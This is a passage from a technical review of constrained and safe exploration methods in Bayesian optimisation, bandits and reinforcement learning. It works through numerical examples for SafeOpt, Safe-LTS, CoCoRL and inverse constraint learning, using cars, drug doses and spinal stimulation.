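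The constraint also multiplies the bound by 1/Φ(−B_c), where B_c is a limit on the size and irregularity of the constraint function. This factor is about 6 if B_c is 1 and about 740 if it is 3. It arises because the model may wrongly predict that the best option is infeasible, and the rule then lowers that option's score by an amount that depends on B_c.

These are upper bounds, and a real search may go much faster. They assume that the learner starts with a feasible option and that readings contain no noise. Travel times from a simulator may be free of noise, but passengers' verdicts aren't.

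### Taste as the reward

In the car and cookie examples, people judge the constraint and a machine calculates the reward. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) reverses these roles. Its system varies the colours of an online advertisement, shows a designer two versions at a time, and learns the designer's taste from the choices. That taste is the reward. The constraint is a minimum click rate, and a separate program predicts each version's click rate from the image.

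A preliminary study supports this division of labour. Twelve professional designers each ranked the banners in three sets of three by how often they thought people had clicked on them. Only 3 of the 36 rankings were correct, fewer than the 6 or so expected from random guessing. The designers' own preferences did not correlate positively with the real click rates either.

The system picks the pair of designs that maximizes the expected utility of the better design multiplied by the probability that both meet the constraint. In a simulated recolouring task with six parameters, about 90 percent of the designs it tried met the constraint if it had first been trained on 1,000 random colourings. Without that training, it did no better than methods that ignored the constraint or handled it crudely. The prediction takes 0.3 milliseconds per image, so a system could also check each design before showing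 it.

The product of expected utility and the probability of feasibility depends on the absolute level of utility, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose one pair has an expected utility of 1 and a 90 percent chance of being feasible, and another has an expected utility of 2 and a 50 percent chance. The second pair scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9. Adding 3 to every utility changes no comparison between designs, but the first pair then scores higher, 3.6 to 2.5. Expected improvement avoids this problem because it uses the difference between a pair's utility and the current best, so the added constant cancels out.

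In the user study, 11 professional designers recoloured two banners, making 50 choices for each. They considered only their taste when using the new system, but had to keep both taste and clicks in mind when using the other, which ignored click rates. Of the two questions about how the system handled click rates, 7 designers answered the first favourably and 9 the second. Nine also reported little stress. One designer said the system without the constraint often produced "ridiculously bad" designs, while the new one offered two good designs, which made it hard to choose.

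This shows that designers liked being relieved of a task they do badly, but it can't show whether the advertisements were better, because the banners were for fictional products and got no real clicks. The researchers had also told the designers that the prediction program was validated, and the two conditions differed in instructions as well as in the designs offered.

The study suggests that a car manufacturer could reverse the original problem and look for the most comfortable ride that is fast enough, rather than the fastest ride that is comfortable enough. The threshold is then a travel time, which the company can choose and check in a simulator. Passengers only need to compare rides, since nobody has to decide how much comfort is enough, and extra comfort still counts. If the three controllers need a reward of at least 5, C is too slow, and B is chosen over A because it is more comfortable.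 The reversal works less well for danger, because the most comfortable ride that meets a tight deadline may still be too dangerous to take.

### When people supply both

Iwai and colleagues call their method the first to add such constraints to preferential Bayesian optimisation. *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) had already combined comparisons with unknown constraints, but it built its models from bump-shaped functions centred on the tested options instead of Gaussian processes. After each trial in *C-GLISp*, a person compares the result with the best so far and says whether it was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. In the paper's driving example, an engineer tunes a controller that makes a simulated car stay in its lane and overtake slower vehicles.

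C-GLISp uses the labels of tested options to estimate the chance that a new option is feasible, giving the most weight to the tested options closest to it. It then penalizes options that are likely to be infeasible, but less strongly when its estimates have predicted known labels poorly. Zhu and colleagues compared it with two methods that received only comparisons, in which infeasible options lost to feasible ones. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with a feasible answer.

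| Test problem | C-GLISp | GLISp, its predecessor | Preferential Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feasible region, a third of the space | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Two overlapping constraints | 96 | 66 | 33 |
| A feasibility limit and a satisfaction limit | 96 | 82 | 74 |

The labels helped most where the feasible region was hardest to find. But in that second problem, none of C-GLISp's answers came within 5 percent of the best possible value, while 28 of its predecessor's did. C-GLISp uses more of its trials to look for other feasible regions and fewer to refine the best answer. Zhu and colleagues also changed the formula for exploring, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

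*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, an algorithm that does not model the constraint. A person compares trials and reports crashes, which can be physical failures or results the person strongly dislikes. For each crash, the algorithm adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every successful one, so five crashes and 15 successes produce 75 comparisons. It then fits an ordinary preference model to the real and artificial comparisons together.

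An invented comparison records only that the crash was worse, not by how much, so it requires no arbitrary penalty. However, the model treats the 15 comparisons from a single crash as 15 separate pieces of evidence. It also represents a crash only as a very low reward, so it can't give the probability that its final recommendation is feasible.

On artificial functions where about half the options crashed, the share of trials that ended in a crash fell from 30 to 11 percent when the person compared each trial with the best so far, and the final results were slightly better. The paper's abstract reports this drop in crashes as a 63 percent reduction. When each question showed two new options, the share fell from 18 to 12 percent.

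Menn and colleagues also tested the method on three robots. Three people each used 15 trials to tune a small quadcopter's backflip, and they ended up with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. Each person had two or three crashes, which typically took 75 seconds to deal with, compared with 25 seconds for a successful flip. The second robot was a pendulum that had to swing itself upright. It failed in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 when the learner received only comparisons and 9 when it chose at random. After the researchers added a weight to the pendulum, the failures were 6, 8 and 12. These figures come from one run of each method, so they are weak evidence. The third robot balanced on a wheel while a person steered it, and that person reported some settings as crashes just because the robot turned too slowly. A designer who wants a limit on danger would have to separate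 such complaints from real failures.

The methods divide the work between people and machines as follows.

| Method | Source of the reward | Source of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gelbart and colleagues, for the cookie | Calculation of calories | Tasters' verdicts |
| Zhou and Ji | Noisy measurement | Noisy measurement |
| Iwai and colleagues | Designer's comparisons | Predicted click rate |
| Zhu and colleagues | Engineer's comparisons | Engineer's labels |
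| CrashPBO | User's comparisons | User's crash reports, treated as lost comparisons |

### What flexibility costs

The kernel replaces the assumption of linearity with an assumption about smoothness, which can mislead the search if it is wrong. In the earlier cookie example, a longer length-scale raised the 400-gram recipe's chance of being feasible from 50 to 79 percent. If that recipe offers an improvement of 2, its score rises from 1.0 to 1.6, which could make it the next recipe the company bakes. Gelbart and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over many plausible kernel settings instead of fixing one. Zhou and Ji's proof takes the kernel as given and also requires limits on how irregular both functions are, which can't be determined from a handful of trials.

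A flexible constraint also becomes harder to learn as the number of features grows. With a linear constraint, the worst-case difficulty grows only in proportion to that number, but a flexible model has to learn what happens in every part of the space. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing preference-based methods struggle in high dimensions because they search the whole space. Its methods start from a promising option and refine it, either by searching a small region around it or by estimating which direction people would prefer. These methods worked best on problems with many dimensions and steep peaks, while searching the whole space remained competitive on smoother problems with few dimensions.

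Those local methods do not yet include constraints. Adding a constraint of unknown shape can leave several separate feasible regions, and a learner that only refines a good option may then never find the region with the best one.

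## Learning without breaking the constraint

The Gaussian-process methods described so far may try an infeasible option to learn from it. This is harmless in a simulator, but sometimes the person giving feedback is sitting in the car, wearing the device or receiving the stimulation. Whether every trial must be feasible depends on the consequences of a violation. Maddux and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints*, give the example of a building whose temperature may sometimes drift outside the comfortable range. The exoskeleton study likewise accepted an occasional intolerable gait. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reserve the strictest methods for violations that injure a patient or destroy a robot. If a crash only spoils one run, they recommend a learner that tolerates a few crashes, because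 it can explore more freely and find better settings.

The strict methods try only *certified* arms, meaning arms that are feasible with high probability given the data so far. The learner therefore needs at least one arm known to be feasible before the first trial, and it has to certify other arms starting from that one.

### Certified arms in the linear case

Suppose a single setting x, from 0 to 10, controls how hard a car accelerates. Discomfort is φ·x, the limit is 5, and higher settings are faster. The true φ is 1, so the best allowed setting is 5. The engineers know only that φ is at most 5, which makes any setting up to 1 safe from the start. Readings of discomfort have a standard deviation of 1. The learner runs 16 trials at the highest certified setting, computes an interval of two standard errors around its estimate of φ, and certifies every setting that would be allowed even at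 the top of that interval. If the estimates happen to be exactly right, the certified range grows like this:

| Trials so far | Setting of the latest 16 trials | Interval for φ | Highest certified setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 4.4 |
| 48 | 4.4 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 4.6 |
| 64 | 4.6 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 4.7 |

The range grows quickly at first because stronger settings give more precise readings of φ, then slowly approaches the limit. Sixteen trials at the forbidden setting of 10 would have narrowed the interval to 0.95–1.05 and certified every setting up to 4.8.

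With several features, the learner also needs to be able to vary each one independently. Suppose the only certified controller never exceeds the speed limit. Its total for speeding is zero, so rides with it never give any information about how much speeding bothers passengers. The learner has to try a controller that speeds a little, but a manufacturer with a fixed list of controllers may not have one.

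Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, avoid this problem by assuming a *convex* set of arms, in which every blend of two available arms is also available. The set includes an arm with all features at zero, which is safe, and all arms sufficiently close to it. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first tries random arms from a small region that must be safe whatever the weights are. It then tries the certified arm whose reward could be highest given the data. The learner observes only the reward, but it can work out the constraint from it because both depend on the same unknown weights.

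The certified set may exclude the best feasible arm, and Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". This loss depends on the *safety gap*, the distance between the best feasible arm and the limit. If the learner knows that the gap is above zero, the random phase can be short, although halving the gap roughly quadruples the phase's length. Total regret over T trials then grows like √T, ignoring logarithms, as it does without a constraint. If the gap is zero or unknown, the guarantee weakens to T^(2/3). Over a million trials, ignoring constants, that means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000. A zero gap is common when speed is the reward and comfort the constraint, because the fastest allowed ride tends to be right at the comfort limit.

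The weaker rate is avoidable. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes an algorithm that can be modified to achieve a rate of about √T in the same setting. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) achieves that rate in a setting closer to the car manufacturer's, where the constraint has its own unknown weights and each trial also gives a noisy reading of the constraint value. Its algorithm, Safe-LTS, adds random noise to its estimate of the reward weights and picks the certified arm that would be best if the noisy weights were true.

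The proof uses the known safe start and the convex set to guarantee that some scaled-down version of the best arm is always certified, even when the best arm itself isn't yet. Shrinking an arm towards zero brings it back inside the limit. The scaled-down arm earns less, so the algorithm adds extra noise to make such arms look attractive often enough. The noise grows by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, where L and S limit the size of the arms and weights, and C is the threshold. The main part of the regret bound grows by the same factor, but the way it grows with the number of trials doesn't change. If L and S are both 1, the factor is 3 for a threshold of 1 and 21 for a threshold of 0.1.

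In simulations with four features and 10,000 trials, Safe-LTS had regret of the same order as a version given the true feasible set. A simpler algorithm that picked the most promising certified arm, without a random phase or added noise, generally did poorly because it did not enlarge the certified set enough.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, make the cost of a poor starting point explicit. One of their algorithms adds noise to its estimates of both the reward and the constraint, finds the best arm for the noisy estimates, and then moves that arm towards the known safe one until it is certified. With high probability it never breaks the constraint, and its regret bound is proportional to

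1 + (reward lost by the safe arm) / (margin of the safe arm)

Suppose the discomfort limit is 5, and the known safe ride has a discomfort of 1 and a reward 2 below the best. The factor is 1 + 2/(5 − 1) = 1.5. If the ride's discomfort were 4.9, the factor would be 1 + 2/(5 − 4.9) = 21, because the learner could hardly vary the ride without risking a violation.

Gangrade and Saligrama limit both total regret and total violation to growth like √T, even without a known safe arm. Their total violation counts every violation in full, whereas Zhou and Ji's measure lets a gentle ride cancel a rough one. A lower bound shows that at least one of the two totals must grow this fast when no safe arm is known.

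### Finding the best drug at safe doses

These algorithms minimise regret, but a researcher may only want to know which option is best at the end. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers a trial of several drugs, each with a low starting dose that is known to be safe. A drug's effect and side effects both increase in proportion to its dose. The researcher wants to find the drug with the greatest effect at its highest safe dose and must never give an unsafe dose.

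Suppose side effects may not exceed 1. Each unit of drug A adds 2 to the effect and 1 to the side effects. For drug B the figures are 3 and 2. B is stronger per unit, but its highest safe dose is half a unit, with an effect of 1.5, while a full unit of A is safe and has an effect of 2. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed is at least proportional to

(1 + a² + b²) / (a/1 − b/1)²

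where a and b are the two drugs' ratios of effect to side effects, here 2 and 1.5, and the limit is 1. That gives (1 + 4 + 2.25)/0.25 = 29. The 1 in the numerator is the cost of comparing effects and contributes 4 of the 29. The other 25 come from finding out where each drug's safe range ends. With unit noise and a 5 percent chance of error, the bound is about 41 trials.

The lower bound applies even to a researcher who may use every safe dose from the first day, so it leaves out the trials needed to certify doses one step at a time. Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that does have to certify them. It tests each remaining drug at its highest certified dose, raises that dose as the estimates improve, and drops a drug once its best possible safe effect is below what another drug is sure to achieve. When the highest available doses are unsafe, the number of trials matches the lower bound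 up to constants, logarithms and some extra terms, one of which grows by a factor of 256 each time the side-effect limit is halved.

Wang and colleagues also drop the assumption of proportionality. They require only that, as the dose increases, effects never fall and side effects always rise, at no more than a known rate. To guarantee the right answer in that case, they have to let the researcher exceed the limit by a small chosen amount.

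### SafeOpt on a line

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for optimizing functions of unknown shape. The original version uses one score as both reward and constraint. When choosing stimulation settings for a patient, for example, the learner searches for the setting with the highest score but may never try one that scores below a threshold.

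SafeOpt needs to know how fast the score can change. A *Lipschitz constant* is a limit on the change per unit of distance. Suppose a stimulator has ten settings, scores below 0 are forbidden, and the score changes by at most 1 from one setting to the next. The true scores, which the learner does not know, are:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
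| Score | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The doctor knows that setting 2 is safe. If trials show that its score is at least 1.8, then settings 1 and 3 must score at least 0.8 and are certified as well. Setting 4 could be as low as −0.2, so it has to wait. After more trials the learner might have certified settings 1 to 5, with these confidence intervals from its Gaussian process:

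| Setting | Confidence interval | Could a trial enlarge the certified set? | Could it be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.5 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | No | No |
| 3 | 2.3 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 to 2.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | No |

A setting could be the best if the top of its interval reaches 2.3, the highest score that any certified setting is sure to have. It could enlarge the certified set if the top of its interval, minus 1 for each step to an uncertified setting, is at least 0. Setting 5 could enlarge the set because a score of 1.7 would leave at least 0.7 for setting 6. SafeOpt discards settings that meet neither condition and tries the remaining setting with the widest interval, which is setting 5.

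Once SafeOpt has shown that setting 5 scores at least 1.0, it certifies setting 6. The expansion stops there. Setting 6 scores only 0.2, so even if SafeOpt measured it perfectly, setting 7 could still score −0.8. SafeOpt settles on setting 3, which scores 2.5, and never tries setting 10, which scores 2.7. To reach setting 10, it would have to cross setting 7, which is forbidden, or certify setting 8 from a distance, which would require setting 6 to score at least 2.

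Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best *safely reachable* option instead of the best one overall, because no other learner with the same information could safely do better. The search would stop in the same place even if setting 7 scored 0.1 and was therefore allowed, because the learner can't tell a setting that barely meets the constraint from one that violates it. A second starting point on the far side of setting 7 would solve the problem, if the doctor knew of one.

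The search also depends on the assumed rate of change. If the doctor allowed for a change of more than 2 per setting, the search could never leave setting 2. If the doctor assumed a change of at most 0.4 per setting, trials of setting 3 would be enough to certify setting 7, even though that setting is forbidden.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits that are separate from the reward. When the reward is already known, as travel time is for the car, the learner doesn't need trials to find the best certified controller, so it can use them all to expand the certified set towards faster controllers.

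People can still object often to an option certified as meeting the constraint. In Lindner and colleagues' model of yes-or-no verdicts, a passenger would object to nearly half of the rides just inside the threshold. A manufacturer that wants fewer bad trial rides has to lower the threshold, which leaves fewer options to explore.

### Spinal-cord stimulation

Sui and colleagues applied SafeOpt to movie recommendations and to spinal-cord therapy. The therapy uses an array of electrodes implanted near the spinal cord to stimulate it and aid rehabilitation after spinal injuries. Physicians can choose from many stimulation patterns. Because similar patterns tend to have similar effects, the learner starts near patterns known to be safe and looks for more beneficial ones without applying a painful stimulus.

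This is close to the ideal case for safe exploration, since the patient feels every trial and nobody can specify in advance which patterns will hurt. The experiments are weaker evidence for the mathematical guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description of the experiments that the confidence intervals came from some rule of thumb instead of the formula in the proof. As far as they know, the same is true of every later implementation of SafeOpt and its variants, including the variants used to tune robots and deep brain stimulation.

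### Restricted and unrestricted trials compared

Lindner and colleagues tested how much restricting the choice to certified arms slows learning when the restriction isn't needed. They adapted Safe-LUCB and Safe-LTS into a method that always chose the certified arm with the highest reward, and it was the slowest method in their toy problem. Their problems came without a known safe arm, so the method first tried random arms until it had certified one.

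The learner got stuck in every problem except the toy one, because the researchers had made sure that the feasible arms were connected only in that problem. In the problem with irrelevant features, for example, a learner that has certified only some of the nine worthless arms can keep trying those forever without learning anything about the tenth feature, which determines whether the best arm is allowed.

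The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original algorithms. Safe-LUCB has a random phase and Safe-LTS adds noise to the reward weights, and both push the learner towards arms it knows little about. The adapted method does neither, and because the reward is known, it has no reason to try an informative arm with a lower reward. A method like SafeOpt, which looks for trials that would enlarge the certified set, might have done better in the toy problem, but it would still have got stuck wherever the certified arms carry no information about the others. The result is a good reason to allow infeasible trials if a manufacturer can test controllers in a simulator, but it doesn't help a manufacturer whose cars are already carrying passengers.

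### The assumption behind the guarantee

SafeOpt guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every trial is safe and that the learner ends up close to the best reachable option. The guarantee depends on the confidence intervals being wide enough, and the width needed depends on how complicated the unknown function is.

The proofs measure this by the function's *RKHS norm*, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that a kernel can build. Such a function is, in the simplest case, a weighted sum of bumps, each shaped like the kernel and centred on some point. The squared norm is

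Σ Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where aᵢ is the height of the bump at xᵢ and the sums run over all pairs of bumps. A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. Add a downward bump of the same height, at a distance where the kernel gives a similarity of 0.5, and the squared norm is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The norm is the same as before, although this function never rises above about 0.64. The norm therefore depends on how sharply a function turns as well as on how high it gets.

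The learner needs an upper limit B on this norm. A valid interval extends β standard deviations on each side of the prediction, and Fiedler and colleagues recommend

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

where R is the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, K is the table of similarities between the options tried, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Take a function with a norm of 10, a failure probability of 5 percent and noise half as large as the function's typical variation. After one trial, β is about 13. The original SafeOpt formula gives about 80, which is so wide that the learner might never certify a new option. Programmers have therefore simply set β to 2, 3 or 4.

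Fiedler and colleagues tested this shortcut on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 sets of noisy readings from each. With β = 2, the true function left the interval at one or more points in 27 percent of cases on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe trial, far more than the 5 percent a doctor might have expected. Because these runs used only one function, they can't show how often the shortcut fails in real applications, where users have reported good results with it.

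Even with the valid formula, somebody still has to supply B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently have no way to derive B from the knowledge they usually have, and that nobody can therefore ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as they rely on such a bound. The kernel's length-scale makes this harder, because a function with a finite norm under one length-scale may not have one under another.

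Fiedler and colleagues avoid this problem with LoSBO, an algorithm that relies on the Lipschitz constant alone. In simulations, it outperformed the existing methods on several classes of functions. The constant at least has a plain meaning. An engineer may know how fast a motor's temperature can rise with its voltage, but it is much harder to say how fast a passenger's discomfort can rise from one controller to the next. Estimating the constant from data does not help, because the trials used for the estimate would themselves have to be safe.

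Other researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so during the search and notes that too high an estimate makes the learner overcautious, while too low an estimate can lead to unsafe trials. The norm of the fitted curve is not a safe substitute because it tends to be lower than the norm of the true function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the complete search is safe with high probability, whereas the earlier guarantee covered only the estimate. Any such proof needs another assumption in place of the known bound, since two functions can agree at every tested point and differ greatly elsewhere. This is especially worrying in safe exploration because all the data come from the certified region. In the stimulator example, the learner would have to use trials of settings 1 to 6 to judge how abruptly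 the patient's response can change at setting 7.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that SafeOpt needs its strong assumptions because it aims for no violations at all. The paper proposes a method that allows a target violation rate above zero and uses *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of intervals based on how often earlier ones were wrong. With a target of 5 percent, a passenger should expect about one bad ride in 20 test rides. Most passengers could probably accept that if the constraint is comfort, but not if it is the risk of a collision.

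## Whether a learned constraint holds in new tasks and surroundings

Lindner and colleagues tested whether a constraint stays valid when the task changes by giving their simulated car three tasks. The first is to hold a target speed on the three-lane highway, the second is to pull over to the right-hand lane, and the third is to hold the target speed again, but with three vehicles blocking the road. In all three, driving is acceptable if the weighted total of the six safety features is at most 1.

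For each job, the researchers subtracted the constraint value from the reward and searched for the best controller at each of a range of penalty weights. They also searched for the best controller that met the limit. The penalty needed a different weight for every job. A weight that suited the first job was too strong for the second, so the car never finished pulling over. In the third, where the road was blocked, the penalized car tried to drive through the other vehicles to keep up its speed. The constrained car pulled over in the second job and stopped before the vehicles in the third without any adjustment.

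The reward formulas help to explain this. Under the speed goal, a stationary car loses 0.4² = 0.16 of reward per step. Under the pulling-over goal, the loss is the squared distance from the centre of the right-hand lane. If the lane centres are 0.17 apart, as in the simulator's published geometry, a car in the middle lane loses only 0.03 per step, so the same penalty is about five times as large relative to the lost reward. On the blocked road, one step in exactly the same place as another vehicle adds 1.08 to the constraint value, which breaks the limit on its own. At a penalty weight of 1, the car loses less from that step than from standing still for seven steps.

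For each job, the smallest weight that produced a feasible drive still gave less reward than the constrained solution. This may be because no weight selects the best feasible controller, as happened with controller B. The search may also have contributed, since it samples lists of 20 actions at random around the best attempts so far and can miss good ones. The researchers could recognize an acceptable weight only by checking the resulting drive against the limit, so a designer would already need to know the constraint to choose a weight this way.

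The test covers three scenarios in one simulator, and the researchers supplied the true constraint weights. They ran their learning algorithm separately in each scenario and never used a constraint learned in one to choose a controller in another. Doing so would be difficult because the algorithm saves trials by skipping every controller that scores poorly on the current goal, so it may gather little information about the features of controllers that score well on a new goal. If the constraint is linear, the old verdicts remain useful, but the manufacturer would probably need more of them.

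All three drives also lasted 20 steps. A car that is always slightly off the lane centre adds 0.05 per step, for a total of 1 after 20 steps and 1.5 after 30. The same driving would therefore break the limit if it went on for longer, unless the designer scales the limit with the number of steps.

### A safe region built from demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues, who proved that a shared penalty can be impossible, also proposed CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), a method for learning the constraint itself. It learns from people who all drive safely but have different goals, such as turning left or right, and it doesn't need to know each driver's goal. It needs a list of features in which the unknown constraints are linear.

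The method first reduces each demonstrator's driving to average feature totals, which makes each demonstrator a point in space. It then forms the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Finally, it searches for the controller that best achieves a new goal among those whose feature totals lie inside the hull.

Suppose the two features are the average number of steps above the speed limit and the average number of close approaches to other cars. The true rule, which the learner doesn't know, is that the two may add up to at most 6. Three drivers average (5, 1), (1, 5) and (0, 0), so the hull is a triangle. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the features add up to at most 6 at each corner, so they add up to at most 6 everywhere in the triangle.

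Each side of the triangle gives one inferred constraint:

- speeding + close approaches ≤ 6
- speeding ≤ 5 × close approaches
- close approaches ≤ 5 × speeding

The first is the true rule. The other two come only from which drivers the learner happened to observe. Now suppose the car has to drive straight on, and the manufacturer has four controllers:

| Controller | Speeding | Close approaches | Reward for the new goal | Inside the triangle | Truly allowed |
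|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 10 | No | No |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 8 | No | Yes |
| R | 3 | 3 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| S | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

CoCoRL chooses R and rejects Q, even though Q speeds no more than the first driver and never gets close to anyone. A fourth driver who averages (6, 0) would enlarge the hull enough to include Q. Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove that the learner can't safely go beyond the hull without further assumptions, because for any point outside it, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations but excludes that point. A designer often knows more, for instance that fewer close approaches never make a drive less safe, which would be enough to admit Q.

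The guarantee covers averages, so it doesn't limit how bad any single ride can be.

The learner also has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from a limited number of trips. Lindner, Chen and colleagues give a number of trips that is sufficient. With 200 demonstrators, five features, three constraints and a 5 percent chance of failure, about 940 trips per demonstrator are enough to keep any violation below 0.5, on a scale where a cost can total at most 10. The learner may also need many demonstrators. If they drive optimally for varied linear rewards, the hull includes the best safe solution for every such reward only once they have reached all the relevant corners of the true safe region. With ten constraints and ten features, there can be on the order of 100,000 corners.

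### Grids and an intersection

The first experiments with CoCoRL used 10-by-10 grids with 20 possible goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Across 100 random seeds per setting, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and these got closer to the best safe policies with more demonstrations. This was also true when the goals changed, and when the agent learned in a grid where 20 percent of its moves were random and then acted in a grid with no random moves.

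None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning produced safe policies, although one received the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealized form of imitation, which stored every demonstrator's exact policy and picked the best one for the new goal, did as well as CoCoRL until the movement rules changed. It then became unsafe because the stored actions had different effects. CoCoRL had instead stored limits on feature totals, and it searched for new actions that met them.

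The second set of experiments simulated a four-way intersection, with five random seeds. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the car then had to go straight on. In another, the demonstrators drove among very defensive drivers, and the car then had to drive among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, but it broke the speed limit and drove too close to other vehicles when these rules conflicted with the goal. It did so much more often when the goal changed, probably because the penalty it had learned was no longer the right size. Imitation did better than CoCoRL on the original task but much worse on the new goal, and it broke the constraints among aggressive drivers.

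CoCoRL sometimes found no controller inside the hull, mostly when the hull was small. The car then used a default controller that kept it still before the intersection, which counted as safe in CoCoRL's results and earned a reward of zero. Every controller that CoCoRL did find inside the hull was safe. One unsafe demonstrator would add an unsafe corner to the hull, but the experiments don't show how the method copes with a human driver who occasionally breaks the rules, because all the demonstrations were synthetic.

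Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay what the demonstrators did, and so may do very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support them. If the new reward is linear in the same features, the best point in the hull is always a corner, and every corner comes from a demonstrator, which is why CoCoRL and idealized imitation scored the same. The criticism fits the intersection results less well, since CoCoRL drove straight on there after learning only from demonstrations of turns.

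### Inferring what the demonstrator refused

In *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, the learner knows the reward and looks for actions that would have earned more than the demonstrator got. If a skilled demonstrator passed up those actions, they are probably forbidden. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a friend who makes toast in your kitchen doesn't break your plates, and wouldn't break them while washing up either, although nobody mentioned plates.

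The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. Then it picks a new constraint that penalizes this policy's behaviour as heavily as possible compared with the demonstrator's. With a single task, the learned constraint can forbid everything except the demonstrated route, because that best separates the demonstrator's one route from the many the learner explores.

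Kim and colleagues therefore learn one constraint from several tasks at once. Each task gets its own penalty weight, so the proof that a single shared penalty may not exist doesn't apply. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different start and finish points. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A neural network trained on one task learned walls that weren't there and would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining the ten results didn't work either. Training one network on all ten tasks recovered roughly the true maze, and the robot matched the demonstrators in both reward and violations. The recovered walls are evidence that the constraint would also help with a new task, but the researchers tested the robot only on the same ten.

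In theory, identifying a constraint completely takes as many sufficiently different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, that means 400 demonstrators, each of whom has to reach the limit. A weaker guarantee requires only enough tasks drawn at random from the same source as the future ones. The learned constraint is then nearly as safe as the demonstrators, on average across tasks. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks, and the constraint could still be unsafe on an unusual task.

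Assuming that the constraint has a simple shape reduces the data needed to learn it. When Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint to a linear function of the robot's speed, or of its position, one task was enough to recover the true limit. When the demonstrators were clumsy, the learner no longer found the exact limit, but it still learned a policy that was as safe as theirs and earned more reward. A flexible function can fit more constraints, but it leaves more ways to explain the same demonstrations, and those explanations may imply different limits in the next task.

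### Where failure becomes unavoidable

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². Lorry drivers who have the weaker brakes and never hit a tree are also never within 40 metres of one while heading straight for it at that speed, because a crash would then be certain. From their driving alone, a learning system cannot tell whether the rule is "don't hit the tree" or "don't enter the zone from which you must hit the tree".

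*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a vehicle's *failure set*, the states in which it has already failed, from its *backward reachable tube*, the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable. The paper proves that the best policy is the same whether it has to avoid the failure set or the tube, so a learner can't use safe demonstrations to tell the two apart. With a perfect solver and demonstrations that cover all the safe states, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube, which depends on how well the vehicle can brake and steer.

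They checked this with a simulated car and a round obstacle. An agile car could reverse at up to 0.9, fast enough to back away from the obstacle against a disturbance of 0.6. A clumsier car could reverse at only 0.1. The researchers trained on about 200 pairs of start and goal positions for each car. The learned constraint resembled the computed tube for both cars and was larger for the clumsy one. They point out that much of the earlier work used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same, so the difference was easy to miss.

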